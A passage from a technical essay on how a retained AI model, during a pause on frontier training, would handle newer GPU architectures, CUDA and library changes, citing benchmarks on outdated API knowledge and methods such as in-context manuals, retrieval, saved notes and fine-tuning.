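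The spare version runs slowly because it keeps its results in registers and uses neither tensor memory nor Blackwell's ability to spread one multiplication over two processors. Nvidia's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* says that well-written older programs should speed up "without any code changes". They do, but by less than the new chip allows. The more closely a programmer fitted a kernel to Hopper, the less of it can be reused on Blackwell.

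This kind of failure can go unnoticed. In an Nvidia demonstration, a program with machine code for an older chip printed its opening and closing lines, but the kernel between them never ran. The demonstration left out error checks for brevity. A training program without those checks would continue after such a failure, using whatever numbers were already in memory.

Kernels written for Blackwell should be easier to move to Rubin. Both have compute capabilities that begin with 10, so by Nvidia's rule code with the "f" suffix runs on both, and only code with the "a" suffix needs a new version. The manuals are unclear in some cases. In a question on Nvidia's developer forum, *Does B200 / 5090 support tcgen05.ld.red ?*, a programmer points to two lists of supported chips in the same section of the PTX manual. The second list includes one Blackwell variant but not the B200. Testing the instruction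 on the chip itself would show whether it is supported.

Most training programs contain no kernel like this one. They call PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries, and Nvidia updates those for each new chip. A retained model could therefore write code that does ordinary matrix multiplications at good speed without learning any new instructions. But somebody has to write a kernel for operations that the libraries don't cover or cover badly, such as a new form of attention (the step in which a language model relates each token to the others).

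### Framework and compiler changes in 2025 and 2026

Software changes faster than the chips do. These are the main dated changes that affect training code for Nvidia hardware:

- January 2025: CUDA 12.8 produced native code for Blackwell. PyTorch 2.6 changed a default in the function that loads saved weights, so that some older scripts stopped with an error. PyTorch 2.7 added support for Blackwell in April.
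- May 2025: CUDA 12.9 introduced the family suffix.
- August 2025: Nvidia released CUDA 13.0, and version 13 dropped three older generations, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, as *CUDA Toolkit vs Compute Capability Support* records.
- December 2025: CUDA 13.1 brought in CUDA Tile, a new way of writing kernels. Nvidia extended it to Ampere in March 2026, with CUDA 13.2.
- May 2026: CUDA 13.3 let programmers use it from C++ and added an automatic tuner, which by Nvidia's account speeds up matrix and attention kernels by up to 15%.
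- July 2026: version 1.97 of the Rust compiler was due to end support for Nvidia chips below compute capability 7.0 and for drivers older than CUDA 11, as Kjeka (2026) announced in *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target*.
- Autumn 2026: Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* announced a preview for Rubin, along with a new method of sending data between chips. CUDA 13.5 made Rubin support general on November 4, according to Nvidia's blog.

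The training data of a model with a cutoff in early 2026 would cover the first half of this list. It would include announcements about Rubin but hardly any working code for it, because the tools to compile such code came out months later.

CUDA Tile could make retained models go out of date more slowly. A programmer describes what to do with blocks of a matrix, and the compiler chooses the instructions and manages the memory. Nvidia promises that such code "will be compatible with future GPU architectures", and Tom's Hardware presents it as a programming style for Rubin, Feynman and later chips. If that works, a retained model could write one kernel and leave the differences between generations to Nvidia's compiler. But the method was only months old in early 2026, so a model from that time has very little of it in its training data. In March 2026 it still didn't run on Hopper, the chip with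 the most hand-tuned code. Compatibility also doesn't guarantee speed, since a compiler that handles standard operations well may do poorly on unusual ones.

### Which knowledge expires first

The record since 2017 suggests the following order. The lifetimes are rough judgements.

| Kind of knowledge | Useful life |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic of parallelism; numerical stability | Decades |
| General programming model: threads, blocks, shared memory | Ten years or more |
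| Framework interfaces and defaults | One to several years |
| Matrix instructions and kernel tuning | One or two chip generations |
| Bugs and their workarounds | Months |

The roofline, the fastest speed that a chip's arithmetic and memory bandwidth allow for a given operation, shows why the top row lasts. If a chip has peak speed $P$ and memory bandwidth $B$, and an operation does $I$ calculations for each byte it moves, the limit is

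$$R = \min(P,\; B \times I).$$

Memory is the bottleneck whenever $I$ is below $P/B$. At 4 bits, that threshold is about 1,260 calculations per byte on the MI355X and 1,730 on the MI455X. An operation that does 1,500 calculations per byte is therefore limited by arithmetic speed on the MI355X and by memory speed on the MI455X. A model that remembered only the MI355X result would tune the wrong thing on the MI455X, but it could avoid this error if it remembered the formula and recalculated the threshold from the new chip's data sheet.

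Knowledge about numerical stability is also partly specific to one chip and partly general. Patel and Chen explain that Hopper keeps the running totals of its 8-bit multiplications to only about 13 bits of precision, so a contribution much smaller than one part in 8,000 of the total is lost. To limit this, programmers move partial totals into ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at intervals. The right interval is specific to Hopper, but every chip with limited precision loses small numbers when adding them to large ones, and an engineer who knows this will check for the problem on a new chip.

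General advice about CUDA has also lasted. Nvidia's tuning guide for Blackwell repeats recommendations the company gives for all its chips, such as having neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses and moving as little data as possible between the accelerator and the rest of the computer.

Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* fixed two faults that could produce wrong results. One, introduced in the previous update, made a matrix routine ignore a scaling factor in 4-bit multiplications. The other, a compiler fault that could corrupt values in registers, had been there since CUDA 12.8, more than a year earlier. A model from early 2026 would have no information about either fault. That would matter little if the restart used the corrected version, but every later version will have faults of its own, and those are among the hardest things to predict from general principles.

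### How many generations a model would miss

The training data of a model with a cutoff in early 2026 would cover Nvidia's chips well only up to Blackwell, because Nvidia didn't disclose Rubin's full architecture until July. Nvidia introduced Volta in 2017, Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, an average of one new architecture every 2.25 years. Its roadmap has Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, in 2027 and a new architecture called Feynman in 2028. This history and roadmap suggest a new architecture about every two years, with a larger version in between. AMD plans a new system every year.

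| Time since early 2026 | New products from each company, one a year | New Nvidia architectures | New Nvidia matrix instructions after `tcgen05.mma` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 years | 5 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 5 | about 3 |

The last column assumes that two in three architectures after Rubin replace the matrix instruction, as two of the last three did. It is the least certain column, and CUDA Tile might make it matter less. But it best measures how much kernel writing a model would have to relearn, and it grows far more slowly than the number of products.

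Planned hardware can also be delayed or redesigned. SemiAnalysis estimates that Kyber, the system meant to join 144 Rubin Ultra chips, is more than a year late, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). James (2026) attributes the delay to trouble with a circuit board (*Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied that "our roadmap is intact" but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Nvidia has also reportedly dropped a four-die design for Rubin Ultra in favour of a two-die one (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). A model from early 2026 will have been trained on descriptions of the four-die version, and may confidently describe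 it to someone who has the real chip.

Someone who skips Feynman and its successor needs to learn only the chip in the machine, because writing a kernel for it requires no knowledge of the chips in between. This weakens the argument that losses accumulate over a long pause, but doesn't eliminate it, because technical documents are written for readers who have kept up. Nvidia's tuning guide for Blackwell, for example, describes the chip largely as a set of improvements on Hopper. After five architectures, a model might have to read several older guides to understand the newest one, which would be tedious but possible if someone has kept them.

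New chips would probably keep coming out after a training pause began, because some would already be in design. Rubin took several years to develop, according to Mujtaba. After that, the pace would depend on demand and on whether governments also restricted chip production. Existing models would still serve customers, so chip makers would have good reason to compete for that business, but less reason to design chips for training.

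Chip designs could then become less suited to restarting training. Running a finished model tolerates lower precision than training one, and Nvidia already sells Rubin alongside a separate chip for running models, the Groq 3. After a decade, the newest accelerators might be poor at the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that today's training methods use, just as Hopper's main matrix instruction dropped support for 4-bit integers. With frontier runs forbidden, few engineers would have tried to train a large model on the newest chips, and fewer still would have published how they did it. A slower succession of chips could therefore leave a retained model with fewer generations to catch up on, but much less published material about training on them.

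## How models fare with software newer than their training data

Researchers have measured staleness much more thoroughly for software libraries than for chips. A library is a collection of ready-made functions, and its interface is the set of names, arguments and results that other programs rely on. When the maintainers change the interface, old code may crash, return different results, or keep working for a while with a warning. Their tests cover PyTorch and JAX, so part of this evidence is directly about software that a restart of training would use.

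A typical change is small. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, wrote 328 Python problems around documented changes in 26 libraries. One problem calls for a violin plot, a chart of how values are spread out, with its smoothing scaled by 1.5, in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, used an argument that the maintainers had deprecated, which means marked for removal:

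```python
# GPT-4o mini's answer, in the older style
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)

# The newer style
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

Version 0.13.0 replaces `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and the benchmark's test rejects the old name. A model needs to have seen the new names somewhere, because nobody could work them out from a knowledge of statistics.

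Each problem states which version to write for. Even so, the leading models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, solved only 48 to 51%. Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models had probably seen in training. These failures therefore suggest trouble retrieving the right version of something already in the weights more than they suggest missing knowledge.

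### Old and new usage in the same weights

Training data contain code for every past version of a library, mostly without labels, so a model's preference for the new form of a call roughly follows how often that form appears in similar surroundings:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}.$$

This account is simplified, but it explains much of why models write the old form. If the training data contain 900 examples of the old form and 100 of the new, the new form gets a probability of about 10%. A model set to write the most likely continuation, as in most of these tests, would then write the old form every time.

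The best evidence for this account comes from *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026). It tracked the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy through 29 versions and separated stable functions, which never changed, from evolving ones, which the maintainers added, removed or altered. Working from memory, thirteen models filled in missing calls in real code from GitHub, named functions from descriptions with the names blanked out, and listed functions' arguments in full.

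The models did about equally well on stable functions in every version, but they did worse on evolving functions in newer versions. For PyTorch, GPT-5.1's deficit on evolving functions grew from 7.5 points at the oldest release to 24.8 at the newest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's grew from 5.6 to 11.5.

An early cutoff can't fully explain the decline. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have stated cutoffs later than every version in the test, yet their deficits still grew towards the newest releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how little code for the recent versions existed when the models were trained. That fits the earlier finding that a model's effective cutoff often falls before its stated one.

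Scores fall further once software is newer than a model's training cutoff. For models whose cutoffs fell inside the period covered, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 after it. The 8.3-point drop probably understates how much scores fall on an individual function when it changes, because a function counts as evolving if it changed at any time in the period, and many of these functions were the same just before and just after a given model's cutoff.

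Wrong answers are often hard to spot, because code that uses a familiar but unsuitable function can run without an error, much as Ampere's old matrix instruction still runs on Blackwell below full speed. When models picked the wrong function, they hardly ever chose one that existed only in another version. They mostly used common functions that exist in nearly all versions, or made up names. Mix-ups between versions were clearer in the arguments. When models wrote out full argument lists for functions that had changed, generally 6 to 14% of the arguments belonged to a different version.

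Models also tend to choose old library versions when left to pick. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and had them state which library versions their code needed. The answers clustered on a few popular releases that were 9 to 31 months older than the models' training cutoffs. When a chosen version had a known security flaw, the flaw had been public before the cutoff in 72 to 91% of cases.

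When models wrote the version next to each import, only 20 to 63% of the results passed checks on installation and types, and most of the failures happened at installation. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them a fixed list of versions helped considerably. Choosing old versions would also cause trouble on new hardware. PyTorch gained support for Blackwell chips in version 2.7, for example, so a model that specified a release from two years earlier would get software that cannot use them properly. The operators of a retained model would do well to fix the versions themselves.

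Models also have trouble with very old versions. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VersionExec from 316 tasks, each run with older and newer releases of the same 13 libraries. Without help, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.5 solved 41% of the tasks with the newer releases and 32% with the older ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 37% and 27% respectively. Most of the newer releases, such as NumPy 1.21, are several years old, so the models had probably seen plenty of code for them.

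Scores in VersionExec are low partly because Le-Anh and colleagues removed every task that GPT-5.4 solved in both settings. The comparison between settings is more informative and, together with the results from LibEvoBench, suggests that models do best with the versions most common in their training data and worse with older or newer ones.

### Why a version number barely helps

To test whether stating the library version helps, Cipollone and colleagues added information to the prompt in steps. Describing the function that the code needed raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and then adding the exact version gave no further measurable gain. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, however, the version number raised three models' accuracy on evolving PyTorch functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points.

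Giving the version number helped slightly more in VersionExec. Adding a line with the library's name and version raised Kimi-K2.5's score by about four points on older releases and three on newer ones. The same line raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by two points on older releases and lowered it slightly on newer ones. Models have therefore learned something about what each version contains, but too little for the version number to help much.

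This differs sharply from the earlier test with office-holders, where including a date in the question recovered the newer name in most cases. That is probably because news stories often give the date close to the name, whereas programmers usually record the version in a separate file and don't mention it in the code that calls the function. Training therefore gives a model few chances to connect the version with the function call.

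### How much documentation restores

The gain of 10 to 20 points in LibEvoBench is an imperfect measure of how much documentation helps. Cipollone and colleagues supplied a short description of the function with its name removed, which mainly described what the missing line was for and didn't include the new argument list.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the situation of a retained model. The study tested 11 models on 270 interface changes from Python libraries including PyTorch, JAX and NumPy. All the changes were released after December 2023, and the models had earlier training cutoffs. Each model received a short description of a change and had to write an example that used it. In a second round it also received the official documentation, and in a third it reasoned step by step and checked its own draft. The table gives the share of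 all attempts that used the new interface and ran without an error, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Description of the change | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and a self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 34% | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 72% | 80% |

Documentation made the largest difference, but a third of the attempts still failed under the best conditions. Some failures show a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training. For example, NumPy 2.0 introduced the function `unique_values`. When GPT-4o mini was given its documentation, it called the older function `unique` instead and named the result `unique_values`. Altered functions were the hardest group on average, harder than entirely new ones, perhaps because the models had learned the old form so well. For altered functions, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with the documentation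 (87 working examples out of 128) than with the description alone (94).

Outdated training data accounts for only part of the remaining error. Of the attempts that used the new interface and then crashed, 48% failed for reasons unrelated to the update, such as syntax errors. When those are counted separately, roughly one attempt in five failed because of the new interface and one in eight because of ordinary programming mistakes. Most of the models were small, and all of them are old. A current model would make far fewer syntax errors, and probably fewer errors with the new interface.

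Documentation can help only if the model receives the relevant parts. When Misra and colleagues used a search program to pick three documents for each problem, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5%. But the search found only about half of the relevant documents, so the result reflects the search as much as the model. In VersionExec, the effect of retrieved documentation ranged from a one-point drop to a four-point gain. Supplying parts of the library's source code worked better, raising the two larger models' scores by two to six points. This is a reason to keep source code as well as manuals, and to prefer chips whose makers publish their source code.

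Companies that wrote the guidance specifically for models report much better results. Google, for example, supplies a set of instructions and sample code, called a "skill", that coding agents can open when they need help with the interface to its Gemini models. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score on 117 coding tasks from 28.2% to 96.6%. Schmid and McDonald (2026) explain in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* that Google needed the skill because its models are trained without information about themselves.

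Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a similar test on version 16 of Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites. Agents passed every test when a compressed index of the documentation was always in their context. When they had to open the documentation themselves, they passed at most 79%, even with explicit instructions to do so. Without those instructions, the documentation made no difference. According to Atopia Wiki's *Source*, agents without any documentation passed 53% of the tests, and agents that could open it never did so in 56% of cases.

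Cipollone and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the library version, and it never used the tool. Each task involved only a single missing call, and an agent on a longer job has more chances to search, but the result fits the earlier point that a model that doesn't detect a possible change has no reason to check for one.

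Giving a model current documentation is an easy remedy. According to Next.js' *Next 16.3 AI improvements*, Vercel now ships the documentation with the framework and adds a notice for agents that begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know". The operators of a retained model could give it a similar notice and an index of current manuals with every job.

The vendors' near-perfect scores deserve some caution because Google and Vercel wrote both the guidance and the tests. But the tests covered interfaces that the models mostly hadn't seen, and the models were far stronger than those Ashik and colleagues used. The results are good evidence that a capable model can use an unfamiliar interface when given a short, accurate guide. It is uncertain whether anyone would write such guides for training software during a pause. Fine-tuning is the other remedy, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*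 (2026) points out that correcting a model's output as it writes leaves the outdated knowledge in the weights.

### Running the code and reading the errors

Models can fix a mistake like the wrong seaborn argument after seeing the error, as a programmer would. When a model failed a problem, Misra and colleagues gave it the error from one simple test, along with its explanation of its answer, and let it try again. They scored the new answers on separate, hidden tests.

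| | First attempt | After reading the error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 67.7% |

This helped GPT-4.1 more than retrieved documentation did. It also removed most of the advantage of larger models. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of its family, started 15 points behind GPT-4.1 and finished slightly ahead. An error message can supply a missing name to a weak model about as well as to a strong one.

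Some of the messages were unusually helpful, though. The message in the seaborn test states that `bw` should not be used and names the two arguments to use instead, which nearly gives the answer. Real libraries often print such advice while a deprecated feature still exists, but years later, after the maintainers have removed the feature and its warning, a programmer may see only that the argument is unknown.

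Agents that could run code gained less consistently. With web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 41.7% to 55.3% when it could also run its programs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained between four and five points with two search tools and lost two points with a third. These agents are primitive by the standards of 2026. The agents that Shan and colleagues use on AMD's chips keep trying until something works, which would very likely fix most wrong names and arguments.

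Running the code is less useful for finding errors when nothing crashes. In VersionExec, more than half of the failures were programs that ran but didn't produce what the test expected. A model can find such an error only if someone has given it a test with the right answer. Engineers can write these tests for much of the mathematics in a training program, because it has known answers on small inputs. A test is harder to write for a default setting that has changed without warning and makes a training run slightly worse over several weeks.

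### Newer models and larger ones

Recent models do better on changed functions. These are average scores from LibEvoBench:

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
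| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The gap in recall between old and new usage halved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but newer models also have newer training data, which a retained model cannot get. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models make for a fairer comparison because, according to Cipollone and colleagues, all three sizes share the same training data. The largest model scored much higher than the smallest on everything, but its gap was wider.

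Google's figures support this. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash passed more than 70% of Google's tasks unaided, and attributes this to a more recent cutoff and additional training. It still needed the skill to reach 90%.

More capable models do seem to make better use of documentation. The Decoder reports that newer Gemini models gained far more from the skill than older ones did. During a pause, this matters more than unaided recall, because a retained model's memory of interfaces will go out of date however capable it is, while its ability to use a manual will stay the same. The most capable model from just before a pause should therefore remain more useful than these recall scores suggest.

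### From a few versions to a long pause

Most of the tests involve much shorter gaps than a pause would create, and several involve no gap at all.

| Study | Newest models tested | Software compared with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly within it |
| Cipollone and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Within it for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, partly later for older models |
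| Ashik and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, GPT-4o mini | Up to about 18 months later |
| Le-Anh and colleagues | Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Probably within it |
| Conffab | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Partly later |

None of these tests includes Claude Opus 5.5 or any other leading model of late 2026. A current model with current tools would score higher on nearly all of them, so the percentages are useful mainly for showing which errors occur and which remedies work.

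How the losses grow with time depends partly on how much of a library changes. Between 33 and 71% of the functions that Cipollone and colleagues tracked changed, appeared or disappeared over the versions they covered. But programmers mostly use the stable functions, which outnumbered evolving ones by almost six to one in the benchmark's sample of real PyTorch code. After several years, a retained model's knowledge of a familiar framework would probably still work for the core, but not for the newer and more specialised parts. Frontier training uses those specialised parts more than most programs do.

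Small error rates also compound over a long program. If a model gets each call right with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, it gets all of $m$ calls right with probability $q^m$. With GPT-5.4's scores, ten stable calls would all be right about 43% of the time and ten evolving ones about 23%. Models do better than this on real programs because the surrounding code gives more clues. But a longer pause would lower $q$ further, and a training program makes thousands of calls. Quite early in a pause, it would become hopeless for a model to write such a program in one go, but it could still write one piece by piece, testing each piece, though this would get slower.

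Over ten years, maintainers may replace whole frameworks as well as rename arguments. CUDA Tile is a small example of a new way to organise a program. On the problems used by Misra and colleagues, models did worst on newly added features, getting 25 to 50% right at the first attempt. Kernel benchmarks on new chips test a harder case, where little example code exists and a program has to be fast as well as correct. No library test has examined how a model that missed ten years of changes handles documentation written for readers who followed them.

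It is also hard to say how much of this is specific to models. Misra and colleagues list the lack of a human comparison among their limitations, and the papers by Cipollone and colleagues and Ashik and colleagues don't include one either. Few programmers could write out the arguments of a PyTorch function from memory for a version they had never used. They would look them up, and people who know that they have been away for five years expect to need to do so.

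A test covering a longer period would be fairly easy to run, because models from 2023 still exist. Someone could give one of them the current PyTorch, its documentation and a machine to run code on, and compare it with a recent model that scores the same on functions that never changed. None of these studies separates the effect of having training data that is three years out of date from the effect of being a less able model, but this test would.

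## Ways of updating a retained model during a pause

The owner of a retained model can still give it new engineering knowledge during a pause. Three of the four main ways to do this leave the model's weights unchanged and give it text to work from. The fourth, fine-tuning, changes the weights.

| Route | Main cost | What persists | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals in context | Processing the text again for each job | Only the manual | The model overlooks or misapplies a passage |
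| Search over a document store | Building and maintaining the store | The store | The search misses the right passage |
| Saved notes and solutions | Many trial runs on the new chip | The notes | Old or wrong notes mislead later jobs |
| Fine-tuning | Preparing exercises, then computation | New weights | Shallow learning; loss of older skills |

### Manuals in context

The simplest method is to supply the new chip's manual along with the task. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and processing a token takes about two operations per weight used. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to process a million-token manual, plus extra work that grows with the length of the text. This is a small amount of computation, but the model must repeat it for every job unless the operator stores the intermediate results.

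Models do not always use such text well. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional fleet of drones. The one model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks based on them. With the contexts, ten leading models of late 2025 solved an average of 17.2%, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

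An answer counted only if it met every requirement on a list that averaged 16.6 items. If a model met each requirement independently with probability 0.917, it would pass about 0.917^16.6, or 24%, of the tasks. Failures probably cluster, so GPT-5.1's real success rate per requirement would be lower than 92%, but still far above the headline figure. A kernel can also fail because of one missed requirement, but an engineer's agent can run the kernel, see that it failed and try again.

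*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the supplied text, mostly to explicit statements, and found that twelve methods for improving performance on these tasks added little to supplying all the text. Dou and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 points lower on inputs over 120,000 tokens than on inputs under 15,000. The full documentation for a chip and its software would be much longer than that, so whoever prepares the context should choose the relevant chapters.

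### Python for a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe an extreme test of learning from context. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, when digital computers did not yet exist. They also trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, which includes code.

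They then tested pairs of old-text and modern models, trained with increasing amounts of computation, on a set of short Python problems called HumanEval. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and solved a problem if any of its 100 attempts was correct. This measure is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a problem 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Even so, on a chart whose axis ends at 25%, the old-text models were far below the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training computation.

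Levine and colleagues caution that the ability is still far from notable. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit to one of the examples. In the case they print, the model was given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

The 1930 cutoff explains only part of the gap. Scanned text is full of errors, and in a separate test, models trained on ordinary scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scans raised this to 70%. Talkie is also small, and its training took about 2 × 10²² operations, one five-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run.

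These results apply only loosely to a modern coding model that has to write code for a new chip. Such a model can already write Python and C++, implement matrix multiplication and program several older chips, and its developers have trained it to work through problems in steps. It can also consult a manual and run its code, whereas talkie had only example programs. Even a 20-year pause would leave a much smaller gap than the one between 1930 and Python. The upward trend is the more useful finding, because it suggests that larger models learn more from examples even when the subject is foreign to their training data.

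### Search over a document store

A billion tokens of manuals, source code and bug reports would not fit in any current context, so a search program has to pick out a few passages for each question. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a typical design. Its search program cut Wikipedia articles about events of 2024 into overlapping pieces and found the 20 closest in meaning to the question. A second model ranked those 20, and the program put the best four into the context. The table gives accuracy on four-choice questions for three small models whose training data ended before 2024. Guessing would score 25%.

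| | Unaided | With search | Fine-tuned on raw text | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Letting a model search a store of documents more than doubled its accuracy without changing its weights. The store lasts as long as someone maintains it, and an engineer can correct a wrong page in a minute.

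Search results depend on the query. In one of the library tests, a search program found only about half of the relevant documents. A retained model could do worse with a new chip, because it would tend to search using terms from older ones. If it searches for `wgmma`, Hopper's matrix instruction, it will find guides to Hopper rather than to the new chip. Labelling every document with the chips it covers, and searching only those for the chip in use, would prevent much of this problem.

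### Notes and worked solutions

An agent can keep notes on what it tried in each job and what happened, then use them in later jobs. This partly answers Patel's complaint that a model gains no lasting skill from its work. Because the notes are plain text, a different model can use them too.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Experience to Expertise*, built such a system, SAGE, for agents that write kernels for Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator. The model's weights never change. SAGE works like this:

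1. It retrieves earlier notes that seem relevant to the operation.
2. Before each test, the agent has to record which notes it used and why.
3. When the job ends, the notes that the agent used share the credit for a success, and retrieved notes that it ignored lose a little.
4. A note that has proved useful on several different operations becomes a short general rule, which the agent sees in every job. Rules that go unused eventually lose their place.

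With SAGE, agents wrote correct kernels for 84 of 88 operations (95.5%), against 74 (84.1%) for the best of three comparison methods with the same starting documents and tools. Notes can also make kernels faster. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports that a record of past decisions and their results made kernels for Huawei's chips 1.43 times as fast on average, over 412 timed cases.

Broader tests are less encouraging. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems in six fields, each with hidden regularities to discover. They measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieved,

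$$g = \frac{r_{\text{with history}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}},$$

where $r$ is the average score. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in context. When the same model kept a notepad instead, the figure was 18.2%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. That is a little too strong, since with GPT-5.4 one memory system, Mem0, did as well as plain history (20.2% and 20.1%). Another, ACE, reached only 8.6% and cost over three times as much to run. On the task closest to engineering work, which involved an unfamiliar body of code, even the top system improved very little.

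One of the tests resembles a change of hardware. Halfway through a series of questions about a database, its tables got new names and formats, so part of what the agents had learned was no longer true. A new chip would likewise make part of a collection of kernel notes wrong. The agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

SAGE probably did better because a kernel test clearly shows whether the kernel works and how fast it runs, and because SAGE's notes all concerned one chip with a fixed software stack. It never had to discard notes about an earlier chip. During a long pause, it would be sensible to label each note with the chip and software version, and to start a new collection for each chip generation.

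### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning puts new knowledge into the weights, so the model no longer needs the text in the prompt. Full fine-tuning can change any weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the added matrices typically hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in the original.

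Training a model on raw manuals may achieve little. In the test on events of 2024, training on raw text raised accuracy by only four to seven points, whereas training on questions and answers raised it by more than 50. The larger gain is inflated because the practice questions came from the same passages as the test questions. Training on questions also more than doubled most scores on a set of older science questions, where raw text added almost nothing, so practice at the type of question probably accounts for much of the gain. Yang and colleagues used LoRA on old, small models, and raw text might help more if training ran longer and updated more of the weights.

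To update a retained model for a new chip, its owner would want exercises as well as manuals. *NKI-Agent* (2026) describes assembling 6,000 kernel-writing tasks for Amazon's AI chips, for which there was no public training data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for code that compiled brought no improvement over training on worked examples. Models can produce some of the examples themselves. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) describes context distillation, in which developers train a model on the output it gives with helpful text in its context, so that it learns to give similar output without the text. A retained model could solve problems with the new chip's manual in context, and its owner could train it on the solutions that passed tests on the hardware.

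The danger is catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models suffer more from it. Developers reduce it by mixing old training data with the new or by using LoRA, which works for small updates but poorly for large changes in skill. Forgetting would be especially harmful if a retained model lost general debugging skill, which lasts for decades, while learning the details of a chip that will be obsolete in three years. An owner can avoid this by keeping the original weights to go back to, or by keeping a sample of the original training data to mix with the new. Rerunning old tests after each update would show what the model had lost.

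### What fine-tuning costs, and what a treaty would allow

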